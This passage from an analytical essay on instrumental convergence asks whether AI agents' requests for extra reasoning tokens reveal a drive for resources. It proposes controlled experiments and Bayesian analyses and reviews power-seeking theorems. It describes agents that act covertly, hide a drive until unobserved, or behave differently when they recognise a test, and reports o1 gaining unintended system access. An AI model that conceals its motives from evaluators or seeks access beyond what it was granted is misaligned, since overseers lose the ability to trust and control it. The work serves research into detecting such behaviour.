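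| Useful for this repair | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% or 20% |
| Useless for this repair | 30% | 5% | 60% | 50% or 20% |
| Useful, for no assigned task | 50% | 5% | 60% | 50% or 20% |
| Useless, for no assigned task | 5% | 5% | 60% | 50% or 20% |

If usefulness affects the agent's requests only when the tokens are for the repair, ordinary task competence probably explains the requests. A general pull predicts a large gap between the request rates for useful and useless tokens in the reserve as well, here 45 percentage points. A habit predicts no gap in either case, because the counter looks the same throughout. The request rate for useless tokens on the repair helps distinguish two forms of general pull. An agent that likes thinking for its own sake might ask for these tokens, while one that collects thinking capacity as a means would not.

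The imitation column describes a crude imitator that ignores what the form explains. A better imitator would copy sensible people, who don't request tokens that will expire, so its requests would look more like those expected from task competence. Changing the role helps tell the two apart, because an agent that weighed only the payoffs would ask equally often in both roles.

A real general pull might be much weaker than the one in the table. Suppose it raises requests for useful reserve tokens to only 15%, compared with 5% for the tokens that expire. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting this difference is

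n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85))² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140.

The 0.10 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection. Testing four conditions in two roles would take 1,120 runs. At $1 per 50,000 tokens, a run with a 200,000-token budget costs $4, so the whole experiment would cost about $4,500 before any extensions. It would still have a one-in-five chance of missing a difference of this size.

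Repeated runs of the same repair are not independent. If the experimenter runs each of 14 repairs ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same repair is 0.2, the required number of runs per condition grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, from 140 to about 390. It would be better to run 140 different repairs once each, and to use the same 140 in every condition so that differences between repairs are not mistaken for differences between explanations.

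### Stated reasoning and internal probes

Reading the agent's written reasoning is a good way to find explanations that nobody anticipated. For example, an agent might write that it thinks the request form is part of the assignment, which would explain a high request rate in every condition. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how agents drift from their assigned goals, finds that the goals agents state at the end of a run generally match their behaviour.

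But an agent can name a real reason and still misjudge how much it mattered. In a companion to their work on test design, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, yet ethics wasn't the reason Kimi gave most often. When the researchers changed only the recipient, Kimi disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs but to a regulator in only 23%, which suggests that it was responding partly to who had money at stake.

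Written reasoning can also leave out a motive. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, varied agents' goals, pressures and supervision separately. They found that some agents' reasoning revealed a hidden plan before they acted on it, while other agents acted covertly without writing one down. Reasoning that never mentions wanting tokens for later is therefore only weak evidence that the agent doesn't want them.

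Researchers can use internal probes to avoid relying on what the agent writes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to test whether information about a goal is present before and after the agent reasons. In the budget experiment, a probe could look for an estimate of how much more thinking would help. If that estimate appeared just before useful requests but not before useless ones, the competence explanation would become more plausible.

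But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To show that an estimate affects the request, researchers would have to change the estimate inside the model and see whether the request changes too. Research on animals shows how this kind of intervention can help separate explanations. For decades, psychologists had two possible explanations for why rats became passive after shocks they couldn't escape. The rats might have learned that their actions were useless, or passivity might be the default response, which rats with control learn to suppress. Schulz and Scheuber describe how Amat and colleagues switched off a brain region while rats were stopping the shocks. The rats still learned to stop them, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second explanation.

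Schulz and Scheuber suggest a similar test for habits in AI agents. Researchers would disable the connection between a cue, such as a low token counter, and the response. If the agent then stopped asking for worthless tokens, habit would be a good explanation. Researchers would need access to the model's internals, and there may be no way to separate the connection from the rest of the network. A probe also needs a clear signal, which Oladri and colleagues' classifiers mostly lacked.

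### What defeats the tests

An agent that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the testers want. Järviniemi and colleagues found that recent Claude models often mentioned being tested, and they warn that this may limit how well their results generalise. Aditya and Gerson distinguish noticing that a setting is artificial from working out what it measures. In the email test, Kimi sometimes remarked that the situation might be a simulation, but it disclosed the problem about as often in those runs as in others. It is a bigger problem if an agent guesses that the experiment measures thrift, because it can then choose the answer that looks good. A company could avoid an artificial setting by randomly varying the price or terms of an extension across real repairs.

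Mixed causes are harder to separate. In the email test, disclosure fell to about 3% only after Aditya and Gerson removed several motives together, and some causes became visible only after they had removed stronger ones. Budget requests could work the same way. If an agent asks both out of habit and because it accurately estimates the gain, it may keep asking out of habit when the benefit is removed. An experimenter who tested only the benefit would then wrongly conclude that it never mattered. Testing combinations of changes helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight changes, each present or absent, give 256 combinations, which would take 35,840 runs at 140 runs per combination.

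The hardest case is an agent that has a general drive to get more budget but asks only where asking looks reasonable. It requests tokens that are useful for the repair but not the spare tokens in the reserve, because it expects that asking for those would make the engineer suspicious. Its requests then match those of an agent that is only trying to do the task well. Telling it that nobody is watching may not help, since it might not believe this.

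An instrumental drive should be easier to detect in choices where taking more tokens looks ordinary. Suppose two methods of repairing a program work equally well, cost the same and take the same time, but one leaves the agent with 20,000 spare tokens that it may keep. A merely competent agent has no reason to prefer either, so it should choose each about half the time if the experimenter randomizes their order and wording. The experimenter would need just under 200 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent that picks the method with spare tokens 60% of the time. An agent with the drive could still look merely competent in all of these tests if it were patient enough to pass up even those tokens, and researchers would then have to look for the drive inside the model.

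## Should current observations change anyone's view of instrumental convergence?

An observation supports a theory only if it is more probable when the theory is true than when it is false, and the larger the difference, the more a reasonable person should change their view. An agent that hid a drive patiently enough to pass every test would look exactly like an agent with no drive, so watching it should change nobody's mind. Most observations of budget requests are more informative than that, though often less informative than they seem.

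### How far one observation moves a belief

Suppose someone assigns a probability p to the claim that a model has a general pull toward cognition. The odds are p / (1 − p), and after an observation Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × P(observation | pull) / P(observation | no pull).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The three illustrations below use invented probabilities, and each describes a separate set-up. All start from a 10% probability of a general pull, or odds of 1 to 9.

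| Observation | Probability with a pull | Probability without a pull | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for more budget on a hard task | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| The agent asks for budget that serves no task | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 77% |
| The agent never uses an available request tool | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 4% |

The coding agent's request for 50,000 tokens to fix two failing tests is the hard-task case. It raises the probability by only two points because a competent agent without an instrumental drive would often have made the same request.

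A request that serves no task is strong evidence of a pull, even though an agent with one would make it less than a third of the time, because other agents would hardly ever make it. The result therefore depends heavily on the 0.01 probability assumed for those other agents. The experiment proposed in the previous section allowed for mistaken requests in 5% of runs. At that rate, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 6 and the updated probability of a pull from 77% to 40%. Anyone who hopes to learn from such requests should first measure how often agents make them by accident.

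The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who starts at 1% would reach only 23% after the request that serves no task, while someone who starts at 30% would reach 93%.

### If the agent did not understand the tool

Silence is weaker evidence if the agent didn't know that it could ask, which is a real possibility for the agent in Ramp's experiment that never used its request tool. Let u be the probability that the agent understood the tool, and assume that an agent that didn't understand it never asks. The likelihood ratio for silence becomes

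(0.3u + 1 − u) / (0.8u + 1 − u).

If the agent certainly understood, the ratio is 0.375 and the probability of a pull falls to 4%, as in the table. If u is 0.5, the probability falls only to about 7%, and if u is 0.2, it falls to 9%. If the agent certainly didn't understand, its silence isn't evidence either way, and the probability stays at 10%.

This estimate assumes that both kinds of agent are equally likely to understand the tool. But an agent that was always looking for more computation would probably study its tools more closely. If it had a 0.8 probability of understanding the tool, compared with 0.5 for an agent with no pull toward more computation, then not asking for more budget would lower the probability that an agent has this pull to about 5%.

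Misunderstanding does more to weaken the most striking case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent misread an offer of spare tokens, thought they would help with its current repair, and so asked as often as it does on a hard task. The probability of a request becomes 0.33 with a pull and 0.059 without one, and the update reaches only 38% instead of 77%. The update from an ordinary request on a hard task doesn't change, because u multiplies both probabilities and cancels out.

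### Repeated requests and reported incidents

Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent requests on hard tasks would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which would raise the probability of a pull from 10% to 41%. But ten requests from the same model under the same prompt mostly repeat the same information. The calculation also has to include silences, the cases where a model makes no request, and in these illustrations one silence outweighs five requests.

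Incidents that reach the news raise a different problem, because people report the runs in which something odd happened. Suppose again that in 30% of runs an agent with a pull asks for budget that serves no task, and that an agent without one does so in 1%. If someone reports only that this happened at least once, how much we should update depends on the number of runs, which the report may not mention.

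| Independent runs | Chance of at least one such request with a pull | Chance without a pull | New probability of a pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.63 | 15% |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 10% |

The best argument for giving little weight to anecdotes without controls is that both explanations predict a strange event somewhere in thousands of runs. *Instrumental Choices* also warns that the motive behind such an event is usually uncertain. The published account of the agent ROME's cryptocurrency mining lacks controls and leaves the motive uncertain.

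Such incidents show what an agent can do and suggest what to test next, and one can be good evidence if the number of runs behind it is known. But controlled comparisons provide the run counts that such incidents often lack. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took permitted resources that their job didn't need in one of 210 runs. Suppose that agents with no general pull toward such resources take them by mistake in 0.5% of runs, and that the probability of a pull is initially 10%. This result lowers that probability to less than 0.01% if a pull would raise the rate to 5%, to about 2% if it would raise the rate to 2%, and to about 7% if it would raise the rate only to 1%.

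The result nearly rules out a strong pull toward credits, quota and machine time, but it is little evidence against a weak one. The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the 210 runs as independent, when the same ten models did the same seven jobs. The result also doesn't cover thinking tokens.

### Which claim does the evidence bear on?

People use the term "instrumental convergence" for several claims, and those who argue about an observation often have different ones in mind. One is that certain means would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Another is that capable agents will seek those means by default. A third is that present models already seek them. The calculations above concern only present models.

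The claim that convergent means exist is mostly theoretical. Arbital describes it as a logical property of the space of possible agents and says it doesn't predict what will happen in any particular laboratory. A model's failure to ask for tokens doesn't show that tokens are useless for most goals.

The claim about capable agents needs a further argument, as Thorstad showed with his example of robbing a bank. Gallow makes the same point in *Instrumental Divergence* and adds that whether an agent pursues a useful means depends on the risks, the alternatives and what the agent would have to give up.

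Present models can provide evidence about what capable agents will do by default only to the extent that the theory predicts something about present models. Suppose someone gives the default claim a probability of 50%. She thinks a present model has a 15% chance of a general pull if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, which makes 10% overall, as before. Assume also that requests bear on the default claim only through what they indicate about whether the present model has a general pull.

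Her probability for the default claim stays at about 50% after a request on a hard task and falls to 48% after silence. The request that serves no task makes her 77% confident that this model has a pull, but raises her probability for the default claim only to 69%. If she thought present models were too weak for the theory to apply to them, the 15% and the 5% would be equal, and no observation of a present model would change her probability for the default claim.

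### Formal arguments that agents will seek resources

People's starting probabilities come partly from theory. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tried to state Omohundro's argument mathematically. Its model is a universe divided into separate regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. Some actions produce resources that the agent can use in other regions.

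Their central result concerns a region whose state the agent cares about little or not at all. Suppose the agent can run a plan there that returns whatever resources it uses and yields extra ones. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without those extra resources, and u⁺ a result it can achieve with them. Let Δ be the most that any change in the region could matter to the agent. If

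u⁺ − u > Δ,

then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. In their toy example, the regions contain bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. It can burn a bit for energy and spend the energy on flipping another. When it doesn't care about one region, it burns all or all but one of the bits there, provided there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere.

For the coding agent, the engineer's limit corresponds to the region. If the agent does not care about the limit, and extra tokens would improve the repair with no downside for the agent, the theorem predicts that it will take them. If it cares more about respecting the limit than about the improvement, the theorem makes no prediction.

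Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which they say more or less amounts to omniscience. They write that the model isn't suited to working out when a limited agent would start to pursue convergent instrumental goals. It also represents computing power only crudely, for example by letting an agent act more often once it has certain resources. This seriously limits what the model can show about requests to think longer, because an agent that already knows the best plan has no use for more thinking. They suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power, but they don't provide one.

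*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made the argument more general. Its agent moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The paper defines the agent's power in a state as how well it can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3.

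"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Here "most" means that, among all the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer. Because shutdown usually leaves an agent in a single state for ever, most reward functions favour avoiding it.

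The theorem is about optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale. A chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to policies that systems learn in practice.

### Do most possible goals tell us about actual agents?

Thorstad argues that counting reward functions gives little evidence about how any particular agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The count would matter if training could easily have produced any of the shuffled versions, but he doubts this for agents that can learn values from reasonably good training.

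He illustrates the problem with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that an agent can enter instead of shutting down and never leave. If the network is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If real agents would go in, developers could neutralise a dangerous one by telling it about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of options doesn't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

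A similar objection applies to reasoning budgets, because the number of new options a larger budget creates is a poor guide to their value. Another 50,000 tokens would let the coding agent write an enormous number of texts that it couldn't write before, but almost none of them would repair the billing program.

Gallow assumes that a superintelligent agent is ideally rational and accepts, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about its desires and should treat them as a random sample. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, and if its desires follow a normal distribution, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Over a series of choices, Gallow finds that the agent is biased toward keeping its present desires and toward acts that leave it more choices later.

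He finds no bias toward cognitive enhancement. If anything, enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because the agent can't know what it will choose once it thinks better. He also gives an example in which more thinking would be irrational. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by improving its mind first.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where each result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every result that another offers and more, an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney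 suggests that computing power could have this effect, since it may help with whatever an agent is trying to do.

Tarsney's argument also covers better thinking when it works by extracting more information from what the agent already knows. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can always ignore it. This reasoning is close to Good's theorem about free observations and, like that theorem, requires the information to be free. It therefore applies if the agent treats extra tokens as free. But if they cost the company $1 and the agent cares about that dollar, asking for them rules out one possible result, the present repair with the dollar saved, so this part of the argument doesn't apply.

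Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about cognition partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow's agent can care about how it reached an outcome, so getting the milk after a period of self-improvement is a different outcome from getting it without one. Tarsney's agent can reach the same outcomes by either route. For language models, Gallow's description seems more realistic, since developers train them to care about permission and honesty as well as results. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might dislike seeking power, but replies that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should consider this no more likely than that it likes seeking power.

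Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what an agent with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that objects to only one outcome should take the first option, because it is then certain to avoid that outcome, instead of having an 11/12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/9. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option gives more useful power.

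He concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may be uninformative about agents in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky. A coding agent that depends on an engineer's approval is clearly in the second group.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic question of what it means to promote a goal. On a probabilistic account, extra tokens promote the repair if they make success more likely. This account seems natural for a repair with thirty tests, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose goal has no clear test of success.

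These results give some support to the claim that convergent means exist. They support the claim about capable agents only if those agents are close to ideal optimisers and their goals resemble a random sample. Present models meet neither condition, so nobody can use the theorems to derive a probability, whether 10% or any other figure, of a general tendency to pursue those means.

### When the evidence surprises nobody

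People who already expected such behaviour, like the critic in the debate over shutdown, learn little from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect their theorems to seem trivial to readers who find Omohundro's argument obvious.

That attitude is reasonable, but someone who says that requests were only to be expected should also take their absence seriously, unless the expectation applied only to future, more capable agents. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a present model has a general pull. With the illustrative likelihoods above, a request on a hard task raises that confidence to 92%, while the absence of one lowers it to 77%.

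A 2024 test of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, can look like confirmation of instrumental convergence or like an unremarkable event. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* reports that during testing on computer security tasks, OpenAI asked the model to break into a protected file, but set up the test so badly that the file was unreachable. The model found a misconfigured part of the system, gained access it wasn't supposed to have, and used it to get the file. OpenAI called this harmless, but said it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

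The blogger Scott Alexander was less impressed, because OpenAI had told a model to hack and had not told it to leave the testers' own systems alone. A model with no general interest in resources would probably have done the same, so the episode is weak evidence of such an interest (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Access to those systems was useful for the assigned task, so the episode is at most an example of narrow convergence.

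### Explaining away every warning

Alexander is uneasy about his own conclusion. He writes that in 2010 people could easily have said what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users to achieve its goals, act in ways its creators never wanted, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. AI systems have since done all of these things, in some sense, and each time there was a dull explanation. He compares this with the use of chess as a test of intelligence. People once thought a machine would have to be intelligent to beat the world chess champion, but after one did, they decided that chess was a poor test.

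He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and regards it as a routine security problem. But he can't say that the dull explanations are wrong, since nobody in the 1960s should have concluded that ELIZA, a simple chatbot, had solved intelligence.

Likelihood ratios help separate fair explanations from excuses. A mundane explanation is fair if it made the event probable before anyone saw it. OpenAI's instruction to hack into a file easily meets this standard. An explanation such as "quirks of training" usually doesn't, because it can be made to fit almost any behaviour. Yet it can't make an agent both 90% likely to ask for budget and 90% likely to stay silent, since the two probabilities must add up to 100%. People who rely on such explanations should say in advance what they expect, and so should people who attribute the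 behaviour to a drive.

Alexander also observes that a single advance tends to look like a trick, while many advances together make critics look as if they keep changing their standards. Both impressions can be right. Each request on a hard task is weak evidence of a general instrumental drive, but ten independent requests would matter. It would be a mistake to dismiss all ten because each one was weak, or to count ten retellings of one incident as ten observations.

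### Can weak agents test the theory?

Critics can complain that no evidence could count against the theory. If a weak model doesn't seek resources, supporters can blame its weakness, and if a strong one doesn't, they can say that its developers trained the tendency out of it or that it is waiting for a better opportunity.

Supporters said early on that weak models wouldn't count as evidence. Arbital judged that the machine-learning systems of 2016 were well below the level at which the behaviour should appear. So supporters didn't invent the exemption for weak systems after the experiments failed.

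That defence weakens as models improve. Current agents are able to ask for more budget, and their poor judgement of how much they need could explain why they fail to ask at the right time. Poor judgement explains less well why an agent would almost never take resources it was allowed to have.

How testable the theory is depends on what its supporters are willing to predict. In the earlier illustration, the default claim implied a 15% chance that a present model had a general pull, and silence lowered the claim's probability from 50% to 48%. Suppose a supporter puts the chance at 60% for the next generation of models, while critics stay at 5%. Silence from one of those models would then lower the probability of the default claim to 39%, and a request that served no task would raise it to 88%. A supporter who expects the tendency to grow with capability should be able to name such a figure.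 The formal models don't provide one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe what a sufficiently powerful agent would do if it worked out how, but they don't specify how much power is sufficient.

Instrumental convergence describes what agents do by default, so we learn little about it when a model trained to respect spending limits respects them. If researchers can't compare that model with a version that lacks this training, they can still look for a trend across models. AISI's study of 23 models, though not a direct test, found no clear trend toward strategic behaviour as models became more capable. This is weak evidence against the idea that such behaviour grows steadily with capability.

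Recent work leaves the burden of proof in dispute. Thorstad (2026) argues that international concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading arguments from power-seeking don't provide one. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a more experimental paper, concludes that the rule-breaking it found doesn't necessarily involve planning against human interests, and that such tendencies can be measured reliably in current agents. Gallow, though sceptical of the theory, also wants more careful empirical work and less speculation.

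Tarsney adds that justifying concern takes a much lower probability than justifying belief. He writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Likewise, an engineer doesn't have to believe that her coding agent has a general drive to get more reasoning budget before she puts its token limit in a file it can't edit.
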